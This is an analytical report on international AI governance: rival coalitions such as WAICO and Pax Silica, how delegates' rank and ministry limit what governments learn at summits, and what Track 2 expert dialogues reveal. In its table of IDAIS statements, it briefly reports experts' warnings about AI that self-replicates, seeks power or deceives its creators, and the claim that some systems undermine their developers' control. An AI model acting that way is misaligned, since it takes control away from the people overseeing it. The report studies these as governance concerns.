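Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, no country formally announced it would join until 29 signed the agreement together a year later. In the meantime, Chinese officials lobbied Southeast Asian governments heavily and offered them "exclusive privileges", according to a South China Morning Post report cited in The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc*. So China used one meeting to propose the organization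 and another to announce the result, and seems to have done much of the persuading in private.

The 29 founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include ten African and twelve Asian countries, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* names them all, and its regional totals match those from Reuters. No G7 or EU country joined, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more governments that signed on 30 and 31 July, including Viet Nam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania. The total had reached 38 by mid-August, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

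WAICO has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica, but its members have not necessarily promised more. Specialists at the July forum that Tanner and colleagues summarised considered WAICO an exercise in appearances with no clear commitments. They also said that it had few African participants, which is hard to reconcile with Reuters' count of ten. Members' stated reasons for joining are also vague. Ethiopia's technology ministry said that joining reflected the country's "growing commitment" to AI and digital transformation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026).

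Other governments may learn more from ratification than from these signatures, because each member must take the agreement through its own legal procedures to ratify it. In November 2026, China said that its legislature had ratified the agreement and that it was taking the lead in ratifying it (Mchunu 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*).

Ten partners joined Pax Silica around its second summit in June 2026, including the EU, Germany, Argentina, Chile and Kazakhstan. At the same summit, the United States and 34 others signed a broader statement on AI opportunity, covering cooperation on research, computing infrastructure, energy and minerals, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. At least 11 of the 35 signatories therefore endorsed an American approach to AI without belonging to Pax Silica,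 which has 24 members.

In November a smaller group, the United States and nine other members, went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration at a retreat for Pax Silica's founders. In the text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they proposed five working groups and reaffirmed that they would cooperate in enforcing their policies to keep sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". Germany and Kazakhstan did not sign, but they probably did not refuse. All ten signatories had joined Pax Silica by February 2026, so the organisers may have invited only the earliest members.

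The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains that the ten signatories, unlike China, also accepted the term "super intelligence", which Trump has ordered the US government to use. Adopting a word is a small favour, but India, Japan and the United Kingdom were evidently willing to do it for the United States.

Members' aims for Pax Silica became clearer after they joined. Participants in the July forum said that many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to advanced American models, because the US government had held up the release of one such model, Anthropic's Fable 5. Several participants questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The work starts with a system to speed up shipments of chips and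 minerals through Panama's ports.

### Governments in more than one group

By October 2026, Kazakhstan was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that also belonged to WAICO, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. The overlaps in membership are different if the safety institutes are included.

| Government | Founding member of the institutes' network | Pax Silica | WAICO |
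|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Invited |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Invited |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Invited |
| Japan, South Korea, Australia, United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No |

Kazakhstan's AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington three weeks before the WAICO ceremony. In Shanghai, President Tokayev sat beside Xi and told the conference that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. According to RUSI, Kazakhstan needs technology from both the United States and China and wants a say in the rules. It can also bargain with its critical minerals, which the United States wants. Membership in both groups shows other governments that Kazakhstan thinks it can deal with both sides, but not which side it would choose if it had to.

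The US government's reaction may have revealed more than Kazakhstan's signatures did. In August 2026 the State Department was preparing a letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Officials wrote in the draft that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing," and that signing the statement was a commitment governments could not combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. If it did, it was adding a condition to a non-binding statement after governments had signed it.

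Such a condition would make membership more informative, because a government that chose Pax Silica would have to give up WAICO. But it could also drive away governments that want to work with both sides. Whether they can do so seems to depend largely on the organisers. Kenya could join both the institutes' network and WAICO because neither seems to have asked it to choose. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are founding members of WAICO and also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France proposed.

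China has done the opposite of what Washington was considering. In October it invited the European Commission to join WAICO, although the EU already belonged to Pax Silica, according to Brussels sources cited in Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* (2026). In November China's ambassador in Washington publicly invited the United States as well, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. China loses nothing if the invitations are declined and may weaken Pax Silica if they are accepted, so they are poor evidence that Beijing expects or even wants American membership.

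A coalition's leader can also show little loyalty to its members. Singapore, a founding member of the US-led Pax Silica, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day, the United States issued the chip rule described earlier, which covers exports to Singapore, so membership did not guarantee an exemption from new controls.

### What middle powers and small states gain

Middle powers, countries with some influence but not enough to set the rules themselves, have the most to gain from hearing many positions at once. Small states have similar interests but fewer diplomats. A country with a dozen embassies could not collect the views of the 163 countries at the UN Dialogue one capital at a time. Separate meetings between every pair of those countries would have required more than 13,000 meetings.

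A small government may not manage to learn other governments' positions at a summit. In *Unequal Actors in Equalising Institutions* (2013), Diana Panke studied negotiations in the UN General Assembly and found that smaller and poorer states often take little part, partly because they have few staff and their diplomats lack instructions from home. A delegation of two people can listen to speeches in the main hall but will miss most of the private conversations in which others test drafts. Existing groups of states can help by sharing the work. Singapore started a digital programme within the Forum of Small States, which dates from 1992 and has 108 members, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *新加坡将考虑世界人工智能合作组织邀请* (2026).

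Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, gave an unusually full explanation of how such a government chooses its groups. She told Parliament in September that Singapore was considering WAICO's invitation and would decide based on the group's purpose, what interests they shared and how it fitted with Singapore's other arrangements. She said it was still hard to know which standards organisations would become influential, so Singapore would keep in touch with all of them. Most companies in Singapore also operate in other countries, and the government wants the different standards to be compatible. Teo spoke weeks after the press reported Washington's draft letter, so Singapore was at least willing to be seen considering both groups.

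Singapore attends these meetings partly so that it will have contacts in whichever group turns out to matter. Those contacts make it a useful intermediary, but other governments can't easily count on it as a partner, because its attendance shows little more than interest.

Brazil joined WAICO as a founder while its legislators worked on an AI bill modelled on the EU's approach. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (2026) interprets this as hedging between the two sides. Founding members usually help to write an organisation's first rules, so Brazil may also have more influence over WAICO than later members. Its draft law is probably a better guide than its WAICO membership to how it wants to regulate AI.

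### Did existing ties decide who joined?

These groups may reflect trade and security ties that long predate discussions of AI, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. Seven of the ten founding members of the institutes' network later joined Pax Silica, and most of the seven are close American allies. Russia, Belarus and Cuba would have preferred a Chinese organisation to an American one even without a conference. Only four of WAICO's 29 founders (Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya) had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so the group is very unlikely to have grown out of the first summit.

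But a country's existing ties can favor different coalitions. China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea, Australia and Chile, yet all four are in Pax Silica. Security ties explain why the first three are members, but not why Chile is. Viet Nam signed the WAICO agreement despite its long-running maritime dispute with China.

Southeast Asia is a particularly difficult case for the sceptic. Of the eleven members of ASEAN, the regional association, seven had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July and two, Singapore and the Philippines, were in Pax Silica. ASEAN has no common position on either group. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* attributed the first round of decisions to differences in development needs, regulation and technology partnerships rather than to a clear regional split. The article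 counted Viet Nam among the countries that had stayed out, but Viet Nam signed two weeks later, so its absence from the July ceremony was not a refusal.

Old ties do not settle everything. Chinese officials needed to lobby their neighbours and offer them privileges, and Kazakhstan's second membership alarmed Washington, so the Chinese and US governments were evidently unsure what others would do. But much of this uncertainty seems to have been resolved in bilateral talks, which weakens the case for crediting the meetings. India joined Pax Silica on 20 February 2026, the last day of the summit it was hosting in New Delhi, which a senior State Department delegation was visiting at the time. The summit was a convenient occasion for signing, but the two governments had probably settled the terms beforehand.

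The network of AI safety institutes is better evidence that the meetings help governments build coalitions, though the evidence is modest. Britain and the United States agreed to work together on testing models in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, so they would have cooperated without the network. Kenya had no comparable arrangement with Japan or Canada, and without the network its officials would probably not have been testing the same models as Japanese and Canadian officials within a year.

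## How does the choice of delegates limit what can be learned?

Governments can learn from a meeting only what the other delegates know and have permission to say. Kenyan officials could learn how their Japanese and Canadian counterparts test models because the institutes' network brings together people who do the testing. Most other AI meetings bring together ministers, diplomats and advisers.

In the incident-warning scheme, a diplomat could explain why her government wants notice within a day, but she may not know whether its engineers could detect an incident that quickly. An engineer would know, but couldn't agree to a deadline. An intelligence officer might know about past incidents and have orders not to mention them. A government that asks the wrong person may mistake ignorance, or a lack of instructions, for reluctance.

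### Who knows and who decides

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing. The officials who know most about testing frontier models often have little power, and officials with power often can't evaluate a model.

| Country | Body | What it knows best | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | How the leading companies' models perform in tests | Nothing about release; it can only recommend |
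| United States | National Security Agency | Hacking and defence against it, including secret capabilities | Helps to decide which models need classified review |
| United States | Energy Department and its nuclear security agency | Whether models could help to spread nuclear or radiological weapons | No general power over models |
| United States | Treasury | Finance and economic security | Leads the talks with China |
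| United States | State Department | Arms control, deterrence and escalation | Can negotiate, but has no control over models |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Online content, algorithms and data | Whether a generative AI service may launch |
| China | National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, data centres and chips | Investment priorities; can step in above the commerce ministry |
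| China | Foreign ministry | Diplomacy; it relies on outside experts for technical advice | Speaks for China abroad, but cannot direct other ministries |
| China | Commerce ministry | Trade and export controls | Trade measures, unless a higher body intervenes |
| China | Shanghai AI Laboratory and similar institutes | How to test frontier models | Nothing; they have no formal negotiating authority |

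Several other bodies are also involved in AI safety, including the White House science office and China's ministries for industry, public security and state security. No single body in either country combines technical knowledge, security powers, diplomatic experience and access to top leaders.

The staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, are the natural people for a foreign government to ask how Washington judges a model, but they may not be free to answer. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order. Under that order, security agencies are drawing up a secret test of hacking ability to determine which models need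 special attention, so the Americans who know where the threshold lies can't tell a foreign delegation.

China has no exact counterpart to the American center. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared around the time of the Paris summit, is a network that does not test models itself, although several of its members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, so inviting its staff to official talks would be awkward. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads the talks with Bessent for China, also controls only part of AI policy. Another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, is responsible for science and technology, and the internet regulator reports to a commission that includes Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi. Asia Society warns that some of the people who matter most may rarely meet foreign officials.

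Delegates also have to understand the answers they take home. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it. A tester would recognise this as a practical point, but in Washington it can easily sound like pressure to hand over sensitive technology. The same problem could affect the US-China incident channel. The Straits Times reported that Stephen Wu, the investor who asked what would count as an incident, also asked "who sits at each end". A trade official who received an alert would have to find someone able to read the technical evidence, and the message could lose detail as it was passed on.

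Asia Society blames the failure of the 2024 Geneva channel largely on the generalists who staffed it, but its main concern is whether the two governments can make and keep agreements. Delegates can learn from each other without the authority to make agreements. Two testers, for example, can compare how they look for dangerous capabilities, and they may talk more freely because nothing they say counts as a concession.

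A harder problem is that a government may have no position to report. The United States has not settled which agency decides when a model needs government review before release, and China has not made any one body responsible for evaluating frontier risk. An honest delegate would have to answer many questions about thresholds by saying that her government has not decided, though a less careful one might give her own ministry's preference instead.

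### What rank and ministry convey

Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke for the United States about AI adoption at the UN Dialogue. Five months earlier, the head of her office, Kratsios, had attended the New Delhi summit with two under secretaries and an ambassador, according to the White House. In his speech there, he named the UN Dialogue among the forums that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear".

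Governments usually spend senior officials' limited time where they expect to gain something, so the difference in rank suggests that Washington valued the UN meeting less than the summit. But the Americans had technology to promote in New Delhi and a supply-chain initiative for India to join, and one of the under secretaries, Jacob Helberg, runs that initiative. The delegation's seniority may have reflected this business more than any view of the summit.

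A junior delegate also limits what others can learn once the meeting starts. An adviser can read out a speech her superiors have cleared, but she probably can't say how officials in Washington would respond to a proposal they haven't seen. Other delegations could learn a little from Strickland's rank, but perhaps not much more by questioning her.

Her office also affected what could be learned. Asia Society describes the science office as heavily involved in promoting AI and sees little sign that Kratsios has focused on governing frontier models. An official from the testing center or the National Security Agency would probably have discussed different topics.

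The other large powers also chose speakers whose jobs matched their themes. An ambassador gave China's remarks on divides between countries, and the head of the Commission's technology department presented the EU's request for a scientific baseline. Governments may well choose an official to suit the message they already want to send. Even so, the audience hears from only one office in each government and has to guess what the other offices think.

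Velasco and colleagues note that some countries send heads of state to the AI summits and others send lower-level officials, which can cause tension and look like uneven commitment. By contrast, they note, everyone expects heads of state to attend the G20 and the Asia-Pacific summits. At present, a government may send a junior delegate to an AI summit because it is indifferent, its leader is busy or its budget is small. If governments expected leaders to attend AI summits too, a delegate's rank would be more informative, because sending an adviser would look much more like a deliberate choice.

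### When one ministry speaks for a government

In 2026, the White House science office's speeches suggested that Washington wanted faster adoption and no international rules. But Trump ordered the classified testing process in June, and by September the Treasury was proposing an incident channel to China. These positions are compatible, since a government can reject global rules and still want a direct line to its main rival, but an official who had listened only to the science office would have had a poor basis for predicting what the Treasury did.

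China's ministries also presented the new AI talks differently. The commerce ministry had treated them as part of the trade consultations. A few days later, a foreign ministry spokesman called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and said the UN should have the central role in governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Someone who heard only the commerce ministry might have expected bargaining over tariffs and AI together, while the foreign ministry's remarks alone might have suggested a discussion of principles.

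Officials' statements are least reliable when they concern matters outside their own ministry. For example, the public learned of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI from Bessent, whose department, the Treasury, has no authority over weapons. Other governments should probably treat it as one minister's interpretation until defence officials on both sides describe the same understanding.

One ministry's support can be a poor guide to what its government will do. Suppose a diplomat says her government would join the incident-warning scheme, and her own ministry supports it. Three other ministries must also agree, and each has an 80% chance of doing so (an invented figure). If they decide independently, the chance that all three agree and the government joins is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

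If a leader makes the decisions, whether the delegate knows the leader's views matters more than what each ministry thinks. Bessent is an unusually useful source in this respect, because Trump gave him authority over the trade negotiations that led to the AI talks. But the Treasury has not traditionally played much part in AI policy, and his staff is small.

### Companies at the table

Much of what governments want to know about frontier AI is known only outside their ministries. Asia Society points out that the expertise lies with small teams inside the leading companies. Governments have begun to seat those companies' executives beside national leaders. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, leaders had a working lunch with technology executives. Tanner and colleagues list Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral AI among the companies that France invited, and call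 the move unprecedented. In July the ITU helped launch a commission whose roughly 44 members include leaders from countries such as Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

Executives can tell leaders what the newest models do and what a safety measure would cost, which few officials could. They may also know something about other governments, because a company that operates in many countries hears what each regulator demands. But companies have reasons to make their models sound powerful to customers and manageable to regulators. Participants in the July forum that Tanner and colleagues summarised complained that outsiders see little of how companies control risks internally, beyond what the companies choose to publish. Executives are unlikely to reveal much more over lunch with heads of government.

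Leaders may also mistake a company's position for its government's. An executive could promise foreign customers access to a model in good faith, only for the US government to withhold it. In 2026 the US government used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Asia Society. Trump also ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. A prime minister who heard Anthropic's views in Évian would have learned very little about the administration's views.

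China has a similar division between companies and government. Participants in the July forum thought that Chinese companies talk about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence much as American companies do, while the government focuses on spreading AI through the economy. A foreign delegation that relied on Chinese executives might overestimate how much the government thinks about superintelligence.

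Even an executive's presence at a summit can mislead the other government. The Straits Times reported that Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, attended the Trump-Xi summits in Beijing and Washington. If Chinese officials took his attendance as a sign that the United States would relax its chip controls, they were wrong, because the Commerce Department tightened them within two months.

Executives may also affect what leaders are willing to say. A president who hopes a company will build a data centre has reason not to discuss restrictions on that company while its executives are listening. Velasco and colleagues see the decision about whether to include executives mainly as a choice between technical depth and a stronger role for states. The best way to learn about governments' positions is probably to hear from the companies in one session and hold the next without them.

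### Small rooms and large ones

The UN justifies universal membership by arguing that countries with advanced AI industries have shaped most of the existing rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. Developing countries take part in the Dialogue with full standing, "not as observers", in the words of IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). More than 4,200 people took part in the first session, according to the EU diplomatic service's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026).

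With so many participants, each government has very little time to speak. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists two blocks of high-level government speeches totalling three and a half hours. Divided equally among the 163 delegations, that would have given each about 77 seconds. The discussions of safe AI and human rights were also held at the same time, so a government with only one delegate had to choose between them.

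The UN streamed the Dialogue online, which helped small foreign ministries catch up but meant delegates were also addressing their own press and public. Few officials would suggest a concession in front of that audience. The Dialogue also excluded military uses, which probably kept defence ministries away.

A small group can have longer and franker conversations, but the host decides whose positions anyone will hear. Velasco and colleagues report that the British government invited 27 countries and the EU to Bletchley Park. Three were African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two were South American (Brazil and Chile). Only some of the guests joined the leaders' session on the second day, where they agreed on a further statement.

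Every government at Bletchley Park endorsed the declaration, but a host that wants a successful summit has reason to invite governments it expects to sign. France expected more than 90 countries in Paris, and only 58 signed. The longer guest list can explain only part of the difference, because the text and the American administration had also changed, but it is still a reason to be wary of treating unanimity among invited guests as broad agreement.

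A changing guest list also makes summits hard to compare. If support for strict safety measures falls from one year to the next, governments may have changed their minds, or the host may have invited different governments. The Seoul summit had the same 28 guests as Bletchley Park, so China's decision not to sign in Seoul was a real change in behaviour, even if its reasons were unclear.

### Would two tracks help?

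Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed dividing the series into two tracks, which they called Track 1 and Track 2. "Core track" and "open track" are clearer names, because diplomats already use Track 1 and Track 2 for an unrelated distinction between official and unofficial talks.

The core track would cover governance of the most advanced AI. Governments would qualify on criteria such as their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, concentration of experts and regulation. The proposal lists 16 possible members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Leading AI companies would also take part, as observers if membership were limited to countries. In the open track, a wider group of countries would discuss how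 AI can serve the public interest. The host would invite these countries, or a steering committee of core members would propose them.

This would improve learning among the core members. Each could hear from all the others in only 15 private conversations, and because the same governments would return every year, they could notice when a government's position changed. The proposal also includes meetings of ministers and technical staff between summits. These might do the most to close the gap that Asia Society describes, since people who understand the models would meet people who can make decisions.

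But the core members would hear a narrow range of positions. None of the 16 is in Africa or Latin America. At least ten belong to Pax Silica, and nine were founding members of the institutes' network. Only one, China, was among the 29 founders of WAICO. The EU and five of its members hold six places, and they may often arrive with a common position, as they did in Paris.

The open track would not make up for this, because its participants would discuss a different subject. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya discussed frontier risks at Bletchley Park. Under the proposal they would mostly discuss AI's benefits, so the core members would learn little about which restrictions these governments might support. This would be a serious drawback for a government looking for partners outside the usual alliances.

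Velasco and colleagues designed the two tracks mainly to produce agreements, which small groups can reach more easily. Another model they considered, in which a core of permanent members meets with a changing set of guests, looks better for learning. They would let the host choose the guests, but drawing them by lot from each region would give a less biased sample of positions. They warn of tension between members and guests. Guests who attend only once would also have less reason to protect a reputation for honesty.

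Neither membership model determines whom a government sends, so even a core member could send an adviser with a prepared speech. Requiring each delegation to include one official who tests AI models and one who knows what the leader thinks would probably improve learning more than any membership rule. But many governments have no such tester, and the US government might not let its own speak freely.

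## What can unofficial experts reveal about a government's position?

A private expert can discuss subjects that a government's own AI testers have orders not to mention. Nobody will treat her words as an offer, so she can admit that a policy is failing or suggest a deal that her foreign ministry would never put in writing. But she speaks for herself, so a foreign official who reads a report of her remarks has to work out how much of them reflects her government's view.

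### From invitation to report

The organiser of a Track 2 meeting, usually a think tank, university or charity, finds a partner institution in the other country, raises money and chooses which people to invite. The host of a summit invites governments, which decide whom to send.

Who funds a dialogue can affect who listens to it afterwards. The Pugwash Conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957. They seem to have lost credibility in the United States because much of their funding came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans considered too friendly to communism. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) guide for organisers, therefore recommends funding from foundations with no party ties and no strong position on the other country.

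Organisers often adopt the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Some also withhold the list of participants from the public, though Guest and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should hide it from governments.

After a meeting, participants talk privately to officials or employers at home. Guest and colleagues expect these conversations to be the main way such meetings have influence. Organisers may also publish an agreed statement, which lets outsiders read the conclusions but not the discussion behind them.

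### What participants agreed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior computer scientists and governance experts, many of them from China and North America. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, participants in Beijing and Shanghai agreed on a statement and then presented it to senior Chinese officials and company executives. IDAIS describes no similar meeting with American officials, although some could have been among the policymakers who joined the Venice meeting. It names the hosts of its meetings but not the funders.

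The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. For its eighth round, former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry met off the record in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. They published their recommendations to both governments in the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

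The Singapore exchange of 18 and 19 May 2026 was closer to Track 1.5. Singapore's government organised it, and more than 100 people from 13 countries took part, including staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, the EU's AI Office and an Indian ministry (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The list of contributors also includes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, but nobody from an American government agency. The organisers circulated a draft, revised it after several rounds of comments and kept the points that had broad support.

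| Meeting | What participants agreed |
|---|---|
| IDAIS, near Oxford, October 2023 | Countries must coordinate safety research and governance to prevent unacceptable risks |
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | Nobody should develop AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or enable weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
| IDAIS, Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a global public good; governments should prepare jointly for emergencies, require evidence of safety from developers and fund research on verification |
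| IDAIS, Shanghai, July 2025 | Some existing systems can and do undermine their developers' control; governments should require safety evaluations and agree on red lines that others can verify |
| Digital economy dialogue, Beijing, October 2025 | The two governments should start talks on AI safety, focused on compatible testing methods, and promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres |
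| Singapore exchange, May 2026 | Research priorities in risk assessment, development, control and society's resilience; ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents |

These agreements are less independent than they look. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Gillian Hadfield signed all four IDAIS statements, and the first three also sat on the steering committee in Singapore. The Singapore draft drew on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. A foreign ministry that treated the six agreements as separate signs of international consensus would be counting some of the same people several times.

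### What private experts can say

During the October 2025 dialogue, Trump and Xi were preparing to meet in South Korea, and China's controls on rare earth minerals were a major issue. The American participants acknowledged that the controls were affecting the US chip and defence industries, and the Chinese participants acknowledged that China could lose market share because of them. An official who admitted either point that week would have weakened his own government's bargaining position by suggesting how long his country could hold out.

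In the Venice statement, as published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the signatories suggested that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global safety standards. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed it. Beijing was then protesting American restrictions on Chinese technology, so a serving Chinese diplomat could hardly have proposed a new reason for restrictions. Other governments could conclude that some well-connected people in China were willing to consider the idea, but not that Beijing would accept it.

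Experts can also explain what officials mean. Participants in the October dialogue pointed out that the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) can mean "safety" or "security", and that neither English term matches it exactly. If a Chinese minister promises to put *anquan* first, an American may hear a promise to prevent a loss of control over AI when the minister meant secure networks. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019, and each side has produced three reports on terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Explanations of terms may be the most trustworthy information from Track 2, since an expert rarely gains anything by misleading others about what a word means.

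### Whose view is it?

When an expert says her government would accept a proposal, she may be giving her own opinion, guessing at the government's, or passing on a message at officials' request. Listeners cannot tell which just from knowing that she is well connected, and her connections can even make her encouragement less reliable.

Suppose American officials want to know which of 100 proposals Beijing would accept, and the true number is 50. An independent Chinese scholar guesses Beijing's answer to each and is right 70% of the time. A well-connected scholar knows the answers but wants China to look cooperative, so he claims that Beijing would accept 30 of the 50 proposals it would refuse.

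| What the scholar says | Independent scholar is right | Well-connected scholar is right |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing would accept | 35 of 50 times (70%) | 50 of 80 times (62.5%) |
| Beijing would refuse | 35 of 50 times (70%) | 20 of 20 times (100%) |

The officials should take the well-connected scholar's refusals very seriously but trust his encouragement a little less than the independent scholar's. The opposite would apply if he wanted China to look reluctant. So it helps to hear from both scholars. It also helps to notice when two experts from the same country disagree in front of foreigners, because this suggests that their government has not imposed a position, and consensus statements usually leave such disagreements out.

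Who signs a statement can reveal a little about what a government will permit. Two signatories of the Shanghai statement were staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated body that advises on policy and helps set standards. They probably would not have signed if they had expected serious trouble from their superiors. That suggests Beijing tolerates warnings about AI escaping human control, but it doesn't show that Beijing would adopt the signatories' proposals.

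### Unequal closeness to government

Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American participants, on average, because the Chinese state has more influence over universities and companies. They found no clear American equivalent of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops frontier models with money from the central and city governments. They warn that these ties may limit what Chinese participants can say and affect how others interpret them.

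Some publications by Chinese experts are close to the official line. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) was written by mostly Chinese contributors for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. It calls for a system centred on the UN, criticises "technological blockades" and uses Beijing's diplomatic phrase about a community with a shared future for humankind. One of its two leaders, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had also signed the first three IDAIS statements. He may sincerely believe everything in these documents, but a foreign reader can't easily separate his scientific judgement from the language his setting requires.

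Chinese officials face a different problem, because American experts may be frank and still tell them little about the US government's position. In October 2025 the American participants agreed that both countries should support the AI summits, work towards a minimal global governance framework and promote red lines through the UN. But the US government had by then refused to sign the Paris statement and spoken against the UN Dialogue. A Chinese official who took the recommendations as a sign of American policy would have been badly wrong. Former officials, who often attend such meetings, may be especially misleading after a change of government, because they know best how the previous administration thought.

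The Pugwash Conferences had the same imbalance, since Soviet participants were closer to their government than Americans were to theirs. Historians nevertheless credit the conferences with contributing to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. In December, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told President Kennedy that he would accept three such stations on Soviet territory. The governments still disagreed about how many inspections to allow, and the 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests. But the Soviet scientists were close to the state and probably would not have backed the proposal if they had expected Moscow to reject it outright, so their support was a useful hint that Moscow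 might accept the idea.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a study of such contacts, Matthew Evangelista argued that a few scientists with access to its leaders could have a large effect in a state as centralised as the Soviet Union. American participants could speak more freely, but their government did not always want to listen. The Johnson administration kept its distance from Pugwash because it feared being accused of dealing with communist stooges.

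### Advice for organisers, and what it is for

Guest and colleagues published their study the day before the Bletchley Park summit opened. They wrote it specifically for meetings in which mostly technical experts, including some from American and Chinese institutions, discuss the catastrophic risks of AI systems that do not do what their developers intend. They drew on their own experience of AI governance, the literature on Track 2 diplomacy (mainly two handbooks by practitioners), and a non-systematic search for similar events, which led them to Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, and a series of cross-cultural workshops on AI ethics.

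The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in each kind of evidence. Few of the Asilomar participants came from rival countries, the handbooks are mostly about ending violent conflicts, and the researchers had little experience of AI safety dialogues. They did not measure whether any particular practice changed what a government knew or did, so their recommendations are best read as informed judgement.

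They aimed to reduce the risks of AI by helping experts agree on what to do. An organiser who mainly wanted to learn governments' positions would sometimes need to do things differently.

| Advice | How it helps participants agree | What it does for learning positions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep secret who said what | People can float ideas more freely | Participants are franker, but officials can't judge an unnamed speaker's connections |
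| Consider publishing a readout | Experts can show that people in both countries are worried | Helps little unless it also lists disagreements |
| Invite people willing to look beyond official positions | They may find new solutions | Makes the guests a poorer guide to those positions |
| Set broader disputes aside | Discussion stays on shared risks | Hides conditions that a government might attach, such as access to chips |
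| Consider inviting people from third countries | The meeting feels less like a US-China contest | Adds positions, but may make Americans and Chinese less frank with each other |
| Balance regular and new participants | Regulars build trust, newcomers add contacts | Regulars notice when someone's views change, newcomers widen the sample |

Confidentiality has the least obvious drawback. In the invented example above, it matters a great deal whether the independent or the well-connected scholar said that Beijing would refuse. Under the Chatham House rule, an American participant can report the statement but not who made it. Organisers could reduce this problem by letting participants describe a speaker in general terms, such as "someone who advises a ministry", if the group is large enough that this would not identify anyone.

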